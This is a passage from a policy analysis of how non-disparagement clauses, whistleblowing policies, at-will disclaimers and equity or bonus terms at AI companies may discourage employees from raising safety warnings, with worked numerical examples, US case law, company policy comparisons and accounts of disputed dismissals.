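Suppose she puts the chance of a suit at 10%, her lawyers' bill at $300,000, the chance of losing at 5% and the damages at $500,000. The expected cost is

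0.10 × ($300,000 + 0.05 × $500,000) = $32,500.

Now suppose a lawyer convinces her that the clause is void and the company cannot win. Setting *w* to zero lowers the cost only to $30,000, because in the United States she would normally pay her own lawyers even if she won. If she is instead convinced that the chance of being sued is 1%, the cost falls to $3,250.

This may be why the respondents whom Prescott and Starr informed about the law still worried about their non-competes. A person can know that a clause is void and still not want to be the one who proves it. The sums also explain why a definite promise not to sue can be worth more to her than a correct legal opinion. A vague promise is worth little because it barely changes her guess about *q*.

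Apart from the financial risk, many people think they ought to do what they have signed. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) found in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* that people without legal training tend to regard a consumer as bound by the small print even when the seller lied about what was in it. Someone with that view might stay silent even without fearing a lawsuit.

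People ordinarily correct exaggerated fears by watching what happens to others. Secrecy clauses prevent this, because a newcomer cannot tell which critics had signed or whether the company sent any of them a threatening letter. If she knew of five people who signed, criticised the company and heard nothing, that would be weak reassurance, because even with a 45% chance of a lawsuit, all five would escape about one time in twenty. If she knew of sixty such people, a chance above about 5% would be hard to believe. The company may be equally tolerant in both situations, but she can find that out only if she knows of many such cases.

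Enforcement can be very public. Meta posted the order against Wynn-Williams on its own website. Her lawyers say the company wanted to frighten other potential whistleblowers. Meta's motive is disputed, but whatever it was, an engineer at a company that has never sued anyone may raise her guess about *q* because of what Meta did, particularly if her agreement has similar wording.

"We have never enforced it" is therefore a poor defence of a clause. The company may tolerate critics, or the clause may be so frightening that nobody has ever tested it. Telling these apart requires knowing how many signers have criticised the company and what happened to them afterwards. A company that offers this defence should be able to supply that information, and it could also delete a clause it says it does not use.

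### How far this applies to AI researchers

Senior AI researchers have reasons to be braver than the average worker or tenant. They can afford lawyers, other employers want to hire them, and a company would look bad if it sued a well-known scientist over a safety warning. Some former OpenAI staff said the clause they had signed never affected them. False beliefs about the law are probably also less common among such people than the 70% rate in the non-compete survey.

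But wealth also gives them more to lose. A company has little reason to sue a tenant or a junior employee who could never pay the damages, but a researcher with several million dollars is worth suing. Much of that wealth may be equity whose sale the company controls. She can afford a lawyer, but the lawyer will be most useful on whether the clause is valid, which accounted for $2,500 of the $32,500 problem in the example above. The lawyer, like her, can only guess whether the company will sue.

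A researcher's reputation protects her if the public takes her side, but it can also hurt her, because research jobs depend on trust and a future employer may hesitate to hire someone who broke a promise to a previous one. Wynn-Williams had a bestselling book and prominent supporters, and she still told readers she was scared.

The non-compete findings may understate the effect on speech. A worker who ignores a non-compete gets a better job, yet many still obey. A researcher who publishes a warning usually gets nothing for herself, so a smaller threat should be enough to stop her. But unlike someone joining a competitor, she can act anonymously, for example by speaking to a journalist. A clause may therefore turn some signed criticism into leaks, which still reach the public but are harder to judge.

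The Glassdoor evidence has the same gap. Its reviewers described their workplaces anonymously. An AI researcher's warning is often credible because of who she is and what she worked on, so she may have to give up her anonymity to be believed. The three state laws also dealt with unlawful conduct, but rushing a model to market is often legal.

No study has measured how many safety warnings AI companies' clauses have suppressed. Researchers could start with an anonymous survey asking former staff whether they had ever held back a specific concern, and why. The survey would need to distinguish silence caused by the non-disparagement clause from silence caused by confidentiality, loyalty, career worries or having nothing to say. Researchers would also need dated copies of the agreements, because people misremember what they signed.

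Researchers could also study what happened after companies released people from these clauses. OpenAI released most of its former staff in 2024, and Anthropic released at least one. They could count public criticism before and after each release and compare the people released with former colleagues who had never signed. The people judging which statements count as safety warnings should not know which group each writer belongs to. People who refused to sign may differ from those who signed, so the best comparison group would be people who never received the form.

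Few people in either group would publish criticism. A study might follow 250 released signers and 250 people who had never been under the clause, and find that 10 in one group and 20 in the other published a criticism within a year. Even if the true rates differed this much, a study of this size would miss the usual standard of statistical significance about half the time. Pooling data from several companies would help, but a count would still give a mild complaint about company culture the same weight as a warning about a dangerous model, and it would miss anything people told a regulator in private.

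A company could run a better test on its own former staff. It could release everyone from the clause but vary the wording of the release at random, sending some people a short signed promise and others a long legal notice. A month later, it could ask them whether they thought they were free to speak. This would measure beliefs rather than warnings, but nobody would have to stay under the clause for the experiment.

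## Whistleblowing policies and the disclaimers that weaken them

An employee who is free to criticise her company still needs someone to tell and some protection for her job. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for both in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their objection that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out about the dangers they saw. Whistleblower laws gave them little help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

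The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- Current and former staff should have a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. The phrase appears in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders.
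- Companies should let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because someone has to judge whether the other processes have failed. Leaving that decision to employees means a researcher who has simply lost an argument could publish a model's weaknesses, but a company that makes the decision is judging its own process.

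OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle a few weeks earlier, when it dropped its exit terms. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company report misconduct or an "AI safety concern". OpenAI defines the latter as a good-faith concern that its technology might harm customers, other people or society as a whole. Gaps in testing count, and so do failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing severe risks. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention. She doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a law, so the policy covers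 much more than most whistleblower statutes.

OpenAI also defines retaliation broadly enough to cover a cut in someone's responsibilities, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without that exception, managers could hardly criticise anyone who had once raised a concern. But a manager who wanted to punish an employee for raising one would probably describe the punishment as performance management.

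Under OpenAI's policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and don't have to tell OpenAI first. These authorities include Congress, California's attorney general and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. This meets the letter's request about regulators, but OpenAI did not accept its requests about telling the public. The policy's examples of misconduct that staff should report include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks". An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects people who go public. It also protects former employees, whom OpenAI's general definition of personnel leaves out.

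### A review that is not an investigation

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. OpenAI normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, it may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

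A safety concern gets a different review. The Compliance team consults subject experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. The team may conclude that they do, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

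There are good reasons to treat safety concerns differently. Whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, and researchers might be less candid if every disagreement led to interviews and possible discipline. But the review is poorly suited to an informed but reckless decision. If the right executives understood a serious risk and released the model anyway, Compliance could close the case without breaking any of OpenAI's rules.

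It is also hard for employees to tell which of the two routes applies. Suppose a team releases a model without a test that the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI lists failures to follow the framework as safety concerns, but it treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who notices the missing test probably can't tell whether anyone skipped it on purpose, and finding out may require interviews, which only a misconduct investigation guarantees. She would do better to report it as possible misconduct, since OpenAI tells staff to do so even when they are unsure.

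AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy with whistleblowing scholars and lawyers and sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concluded that the new version significantly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. This count is generous because it combines partial fixes with fuller ones. For example, AIWI praised the new deadlines, but OpenAI specified them only for misconduct.

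AIWI also found important gaps in the policy. Staff have no stated right to appeal an outcome or to take a concern directly to the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not publish figures on how the system performs. Only the EU appendix requires OpenAI to get consent before sharing details that could identify a reporter. The policy also omits several commitments that California law requires, such as monthly updates during an investigation. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to report has to rely on the written policy.

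### When a disclaimer defeats the promise

OpenAI writes in its whistleblowing policy that it "will protect you from Retaliation". AIWI found no language that makes this promise legally binding beyond what statutes already require. It had warned that standard at-will disclaimers probably overrode the promises in the policy's 2024 version. A typical disclaimer reads "Nothing in this handbook is a contract."

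US courts do not always let such a sentence defeat a promise in a handbook. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that a handbook's promise of job security could bind an employer unless a clear and prominent disclaimer said otherwise. A line in small type on the last page might therefore fail. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), California's Supreme Court instead treated a handbook disclaimer as one piece of evidence to weigh alongside the employer's practices and assurances. But it noted that courts generally do not let an implied promise override an express at-will term in an agreement the employee has signed.

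An engineer's offer letter can therefore weaken a whistleblowing policy more than the handbook can. She signs the letter before she has any concern to report, and it usually includes an at-will term. Her employer can also change the policy later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the same court let a company end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, as long as it gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits.

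At-will terms don't override statutes, and a California employer can't use them to excuse a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. They do the most harm where the company has promised more than the law requires. Suppose the engineer warns that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the company fires her for it. If the weakness breaks no law, the whistleblowing policy may be her only protection, and the company can answer her lawsuit by pointing to the at-will term in her offer letter. She could argue that the company gave up one reason for firing her and kept all the others. Some judges might accept that argument, but she couldn't know whether hers would before risking her job.

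A company could remove most of this doubt by stating that its promise not to retaliate is a contract term and overrides any at-will provision. AIWI asks companies to declare that their policies create individually enforceable rights. The likely objection is that anyone facing dismissal could raise a safety concern first and then sue. The company could limit that risk by requiring the employee to prove that the concern contributed to the dismissal. The case would still be hard to win, but the company couldn't defeat it just by pointing to the disclaimer.

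### Reporting to the company's lawyers

A company's lawyers represent the company, though an employee who brings them a concern may see them as neutral investigators. The National Whistleblower Center, whose advice AIWI quotes, warns that they must act in the company's interest and need not pass complaints to the government. Their interviews with the employee may also be privileged, in which case the company can keep them out of court. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the privilege belongs to the company, so she can't waive it to support a retaliation claim, but she can still testify about the underlying facts.

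A regulator or an independent safety organisation has no duty to protect the company's legal position and can keep asking questions after executives want the matter closed, though it may lack the access and technical knowledge to understand the answers. OpenAI partly addressed the conflict by giving Compliance the central role in 2026, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and senior management.

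AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk, but the figure alone can't show this, because most people try internal channels first. If 900 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 5% of both groups suffer retaliation, there will be 50 cases, of which

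900 × 0.05 = 45

will involve internal reports. That is 90%, even though both routes are equally risky.

Under US securities law, employees who report misconduct only inside their company have less protection against retaliation than those who also report it to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation did not cover him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect internal reports, mainly at publicly traded companies, but it doesn't offer the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank, and it requires a complaint to the Labor Department within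 180 days.

The ruling matters at an AI company when a safety problem is also a securities problem, for example because executives have misled investors about a failed test. OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally. An employee who follows that advice and loses her job before contacting the SEC may lose Dodd-Frank's protection. She can avoid this by writing to the SEC before she tells her manager or at the same time, which OpenAI's policy allows. If nobody has misled investors, the SEC probably can't help her.

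California gives internal reports more protection. Its Labor Code protects an employee who tells a supervisor about something she reasonably believes is illegal, even if she hasn't contacted a regulator. But it may not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

### How the companies compare

The most recent systematic comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The table compares the averages with those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column gives each company's 2026 score for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports.

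| Company | Public whistleblowing policy | Average, 2025 | Average, 2026 | Exception to gagging clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No, only a harassment policy and code of conduct | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
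| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy promises that Compliance can communicate with anonymous reporters through its reporting line. The published averages for OpenAI and Anthropic fit a simple method, in which the institute averages the items in each of five categories and then averages the categories. Full marks on that one item, out of eight in its category, would add

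10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25

to OpenAI's average and nearly close the gap with Anthropic.

Some differences in substance are clearer. Anthropic scored full marks on all four items specific to AI safety, but zero on two others, a promise to acknowledge reports within a week and a separate channel for complaints about executives. Meta is developing a process for AI risks in which all reports would ultimately go to its governance staff, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These people should understand the technology, but an employee might be reporting a decision that one of them made. xAI has told the institute about some protections for staff. It did not respond to the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so its score depends partly on older answers.

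Google DeepMind's score shows the risk of trusting a policy without reading the contracts. The institute, relying partly on Google's own survey answers, gave it 9 for exceptions to gagging clauses and 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. Four months later, the public learned that UK staff had signed lifetime bans on criticising Google. Google's answers may have described its internal policy accurately. But an employee whose contract contains a gagging clause needs the exception in the contract too, or at least in a policy she can show her lawyer.

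By contrast, outsiders know how Meta enforces a clause but can't read its main whistleblower policy. The institute called Meta's scores "reasonable" but judged that the company's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams undermined them.

Staff may not know their own company's whistleblowing policy. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one AI insider felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few anonymous comments can't show how common these fears are, but a company could survey its staff and publish the results. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

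### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for erotic content, and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone.

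The timing justifies suspicion, but it can't prove retaliation, especially at a company that encourages staff to raise safety concerns as part of their ordinary work. Suppose 1,000 people raise a concern during a year, and the company fires 5% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. By coincidence alone, about

1,000 × 0.05 × 4/52 ≈ 4

of them would lose their jobs within four weeks of speaking up.

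Beiermeister's objections to adult mode probably qualified for protection under the January version of OpenAI's written policy, since she was warning about harm to users and OpenAI encourages staff to raise such concerns in product discussions. The company issued that version on 12 January, so the older one may have applied to her. Neither version could establish why OpenAI fired her. If a colleague had complained about discrimination, the policy would have protected that complaint too, and OpenAI would have had to investigate it regardless of Beiermeister's views on adult mode.

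Dated records could have helped show whether the discrimination inquiry began before she objected to the feature, and whether the people who fired her were responsible for launching it. Under the January policy, investigators discuss their findings with HR and others, then take them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on discipline. The policy does not exclude a manager whose decision the accused person has criticised, and it states no right of appeal. An outside reviewer with access to both files could have given staff more reason to trust the result, whichever side was right.

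Devin Kim's case against xAI will test the law more than it tests any written policy. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. He says he repeatedly warned his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. His warnings covered discrimination, misinformation and help with developing dangerous weapons, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. xAI does not appear to have given a substantive public account of its reasons.

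Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing. The complaint, Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), makes five claims, including retaliation under California's Labor Code and wrongful termination in violation of public policy. None is for breach of an express promise in a whistleblowing policy. His claim that xAI breached an implied duty of good faith may be hard to win, because *Guz* prevents employees from using that duty to turn an at-will job into a protected one.

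His main retaliation claim has a better chance. He must show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a legal violation and that his report contributed to the dismissal. xAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. His warnings about discrimination may be easier to connect to a specific law than his warnings about weapons.

A good written policy could have specified whether Kim's complaints to his supervisors counted as formal reports, who had to record them, and whether he could still give his presentation. xAI could also have required that, before it dismissed anyone with an open safety concern, someone outside the employee's management chain approve the decision. It could still have fired an engineer for poor work, but it would have had to record its reasons before a lawsuit gave it a motive to make them look better.

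OpenAI's revised policy was tested in the autumn of 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers. They say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "breach of trust". Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher often needs internal data to make a convincing warning, and OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data as misconduct. The company could reduce this conflict by telling staff which evidence they may collect and which reviewers may see it. It already lets them report to a regulator without notifying the company, but a researcher who takes documents to the regulator must work out herself whether the law protects her.

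## Equity and bonus terms that reward speed or silence

An employee with good legal protection may still keep quiet because speaking would cost her money. If she holds $10 million of her employer's shares and publishes a warning that takes 2% off the price, she loses

0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000.

An employee who holds shares in her lab can have a financial reason to stay silent even if nobody has forbidden her to speak or threatened her. The same shares also give her a reason to favour an early launch that investors will like. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company listed in November 2026. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold much more than recent ones.

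### Vesting and retention awards

The usual one-year wait before any equity vests is called the *cliff*. Take an engineer with a $4 million grant that vests over four years. If her manager fires her after eleven months for objecting too often to a launch, she gets nothing. With monthly vesting from the start, she would have kept

11/12 × $1,000,000 ≈ $917,000.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished the vesting cliff for new employees, having already shortened it to six months. OpenAI wanted newcomers to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before any equity vested. xAI had made a similar change a few months earlier. Both companies were probably motivated mainly by competition for recruits, but the change also reduced the financial risk of disagreeing with a manager in the first year.

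After that, the incentive comes from equity that has yet to vest, and it grows with the company's value. In *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao (2026), reported using options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each on 27 November 2026. He sold them the same day for $90 to $92 each, a gain of about $74 million before tax. He still held about 2 million shares directly and options on 11.1 million more. If all of it vests, a 1% fall from a price of $90 costs him almost $12 million. This is not improper, because options work this way at a company whose value has multiplied, but the people with the most influence over a launch may also have the most money at stake in how investors receive it.

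Some companies also pay employees bonuses to stay. In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, The Verge reported that the company was giving many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, worth several million dollars for the most sought-after. OpenAI would pay them quarterly over two years. Altman attributed the bonuses to the market for technical staff, so they may have been unrelated to the launch. The bonuses didn't depend on what people worked on, but someone who resigned over safety would presumably lose the remaining payments. People sometimes accept such losses, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested.

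OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have not published bonus formulas that pay researchers for each launch or for revenue, but ordinary equity plans leave room for such terms. The *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2024) of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, allows the board to make vesting depend on performance. Its stated purposes include getting staff to "exert maximum efforts for the success of the Company". The board also settles all disputes about the plan, and its good-faith decisions "will not be subject to review by any person". SpaceX adopted the plan before it acquired xAI, and it is unclear how many xAI employees hold awards under it. If an engineer with an award thought the board had denied her shares because of a safety complaint, she would have to show bad faith to have much chance of overturning the decision.

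Google pays DeepMind staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell on the stock market once the shares vest. Google has not disclosed how DeepMind's managers weigh a successful launch against a well-judged delay when they set bonuses.

Revenue targets can also apply to a whole company. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue, though the targets are blacked out in the public version of the contract. An Anthropic executive deciding whether to postpone a profitable model might therefore have to consider the company's financing as well as her own shares.

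### Who decides when staff can sell

OpenAI ran a $1.5 billion tender offer in 2024 and another for $6.6 billion in October 2025. In August 2026 it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in earlier rounds, but this time OpenAI bought them itself.

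A company that controls when employees can sell their shares can keep them quiet even without a threat to exclude them from sales, like the one OpenAI made in 2024. An employee may put off saying anything awkward until after the next sale, then put it off again because she still has unsold shares.

One former OpenAI researcher was more outspoken, telling Fortune in July 2026 that he had $700,000 of equity he considered overvalued (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026). His complaint could only make his shares less attractive to a buyer, so illiquid equity evidently doesn't silence everyone. But he was complaining about price, and a former employee might think harder before saying that the company's next model was dangerous.

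Staff sometimes choose to keep shares they could sell. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic employees sold less in a 2026 tender offer than the $6 billion investors wanted to buy, because they were holding on to shares ahead of the stock-market listing. That was a sensible financial decision, but it also left them with more to lose from bad news about Anthropic.

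A listing takes away much of the company's discretion. For the first months, a *lock-up* restricts sales so that insiders don't flood the market. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives the timetable from Anthropic's final prospectus. Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83. Further releases follow on fixed dates in December, January and February, then after quarterly results. The limits on ordinary staff end by 17 May 2027, and those on the co-founders by 18 November 2027.

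This arrangement is better for a potential critic than a series of tender offers, because she knows the dates in advance and Anthropic can't quietly leave her off a list. But until she sells, her wealth still depends on the share price. If she learns of a serious safety failure that would move the price, insider-trading law prevents her from selling until the news is public.

### Giving equity away

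An employee who worries about this conflict could give her equity to charity, if the company lets her. OpenAI refused to let the former researcher who later joined METR do this. She recounts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she also could not put the equity in a donor-advised fund (an account reserved for later charitable gifts) or give it to a colleague. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it.

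The pledge reduced her financial interest without removing it. On a $1 million stake, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost her $20,000 before tax instead of $100,000, and the charities would lose the other $80,000. If she cared about the charities, their share also gave her a reason to want the price to rise. She sold everything in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have sold sooner if OpenAI had offered more chances. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the same discussion that several jobs in AI policy and safety require people to give up or donate such equity. A company that blocks both sales and gifts can prevent a former employee from meeting that condition.

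OpenAI did allow some donations in later years, but staff complained that it had promised more than it delivered. According to *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, the company said it had to manage its list of shareholders carefully because of its unusual structure. That is a legitimate concern, since every charity that receives shares becomes another owner with its own rights, but it is less convincing as a reason for a long delay. In November 2025 OpenAI told current and former staff that they could donate again, roughly 18 months after first telling them to expect this, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that they then had only a short time to decide how much to give, while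 OpenAI advised them to consult tax or financial advisers.

Anthropic encourages giving. It matches employees' gifts of equity with its own Class N shares, which carry no votes, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many staff can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, however, because the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price. They would keep the remaining 20%, worth

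$112 billion ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 = $28 billion,

so even this very large pledge leaves them with a strong interest in the share price.

The gifts can pass some of that interest on to the recipients. A safety charity that holds Anthropic shares has a reason to avoid hurting the share price until it sells. It could reduce this incentive by selling donated shares as soon as the rules allow and spending the proceeds over several years. The charity may also get little say over the company in return for holding the shares. Rijo found that two charitable shareholders had given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

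### When pay rewards one task and not the other

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how a bonus for one part of a job can draw effort away from another part that the employer can't measure. A small example captures the idea. An engineer has one unit of effort to divide between shipping a product and working on its safety. Shipping pays her *b* per unit. Safety work pays nothing extra, but she cares about it and values it at *v* = 1 per unit. If she spends a share *s* of her effort on shipping, her total benefit is

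*b* × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *s*.

When *b* is 0.8, moving any effort to shipping makes her worse off, so she spends all her time on safety. When *b* is 1.2, she does best by spending all of it on shipping, even though she cares about safety as much as before and the company hasn't told her to neglect it.

A switch this sharp depends on some strong assumptions. The two tasks must be perfect substitutes, meaning that an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other. The engineer's total effort must be fixed, her bonus must rise in proportion to shipping, and nobody can be checking her safety work. The last hour of safety work must also be worth as much to her as the first. This is probably the least realistic assumption, because the first few tests of a model usually reveal more than the fiftieth.

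Say instead that her first moment of safety work is worth 2 per unit and that the value falls steadily to zero as she uses up her time. A full unit of safety work is still worth 1 in total. If *a* is the share of effort she gives to safety, her benefit is now

*b* × (1 − *a*) + 2*a* − *a*²,

which is highest at *a* = 1 − *b*/2. Raising the bonus from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts her safety work from 60% of her time to 40%. The bonus still does harm, but a manager could easily miss it, since the engineer would be doing some of everything.

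One remedy is to pay for safety work too. In the first version of the example, an extra 0.2 per unit would cancel the advantage of shipping when *b* is 1.2. But safety work is hard to measure. A bonus for each completed test rewards easy tests, and a bonus for each problem found may reward trivial ones. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure one important task may do better to pay a fixed salary and offer no bonus for the measurable one. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people, as AI companies do when they set up separate safety teams. But if those teams receive the same equity as everyone else, a delay they recommend can still reduce their own wealth.

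Equity is a much weaker version of *b* for most engineers, because one person's work barely affects the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. It is strong for the few people who decide when to release a model, and it can be strong for a junior researcher who knows something that would frighten investors.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft has tried to use pay to make its leaders prioritise security, which product launches tend to crowd out. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into senior US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. A US government review board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In May the company said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards its security plans and milestones. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June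 that, from July 2024, security alone would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus, and that the board's compensation committee would assess it. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, where the employee's manager assesses it.

If individual performance determines 30% of a bonus, security determines only 10% of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was due a bonus of about $10.7 million for the year to June 2024, in a package worth about $79 million. Ten percent of that bonus is a little over 1% of the package. Most of the rest of the package was stock, whose value depends on Microsoft's share price.

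The board made a larger adjustment without using the formula. Nadella asked it to cut his 2024 bonus to reflect his responsibility for security, and it roughly halved the payment, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year. The cut had symbolic value and showed that a board can penalise a security failure after the fact. But Nadella had asked for the cut, and a board might find it much harder to penalise a chief executive who insisted he had done nothing wrong.

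There is little evidence of what the bonus achieved. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had nearly completed five of the 28 objectives in its security programme and made significant progress on another eleven, but it had chosen the objectives and assessed the progress itself. Three months later, attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. The flaws may have been in old code, so the attacks don't prove that the bonus failed. Microsoft also moved thousands of engineers to security work and faced pressure from Congress and its government customers at the same time, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from pay.

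An AI company that copied Microsoft's scheme would find safety harder to measure. Microsoft can count the accounts that still lack a secure login, but an AI lab may go years without a catastrophe whether its leaders are careful or lucky. A target such as "complete all required evaluations" would reward leaders for requiring fewer. The people judging their performance would need access to the evaluations themselves and would preferably hold no equity in the company. At Anthropic, the trustees who elect a majority of the board might fill this role, since the company describes them as "financially disinterested". The directors they elect set executive pay, or appoint the people who do, and could ask the trustees for their view on safety first.

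### What equity buys, and what it costs

Equity helps a company that takes safety seriously. A young lab can't match Google's or Meta's cash salaries, so without equity it might lose its best safety researchers to companies that care less about safety. Vesting keeps people around long enough to finish difficult work. Equity also produces money for causes that governments neglect, including AI safety research. AsiaOne quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who expects AI donors to act with unusual urgency but thinks few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe".

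Equity can make people braver once they have sold it, because an engineer with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign and spend a year unemployed. This is a good argument for fast vesting and frequent, open sales, but not for long restrictions or company control over who may sell.

Shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster, so equity gives staff some reason to be careful. The trouble is that they lose only what their shares are worth. Consider a launch that would add $15 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, with a 0.5% chance of a disaster that destroys it. Shareholders can expect to gain

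0.995 × $15 billion − 0.005 × $1,500 billion ≈ $7.4 billion.

If the disaster would also do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, their expected loss is 0.005 × $10 trillion, or $50 billion. The launch is therefore a terrible bet for the public, even though people paid in shares can expect to gain from it.

There is almost no direct evidence that pay terms have changed a safety decision at an AI company. The closest case is the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. Employees were expecting a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Money surely mattered to some of them, but many admired Altman, the board had barely explained its decision, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. It was also unclear at the time whether the dispute was about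 safety.

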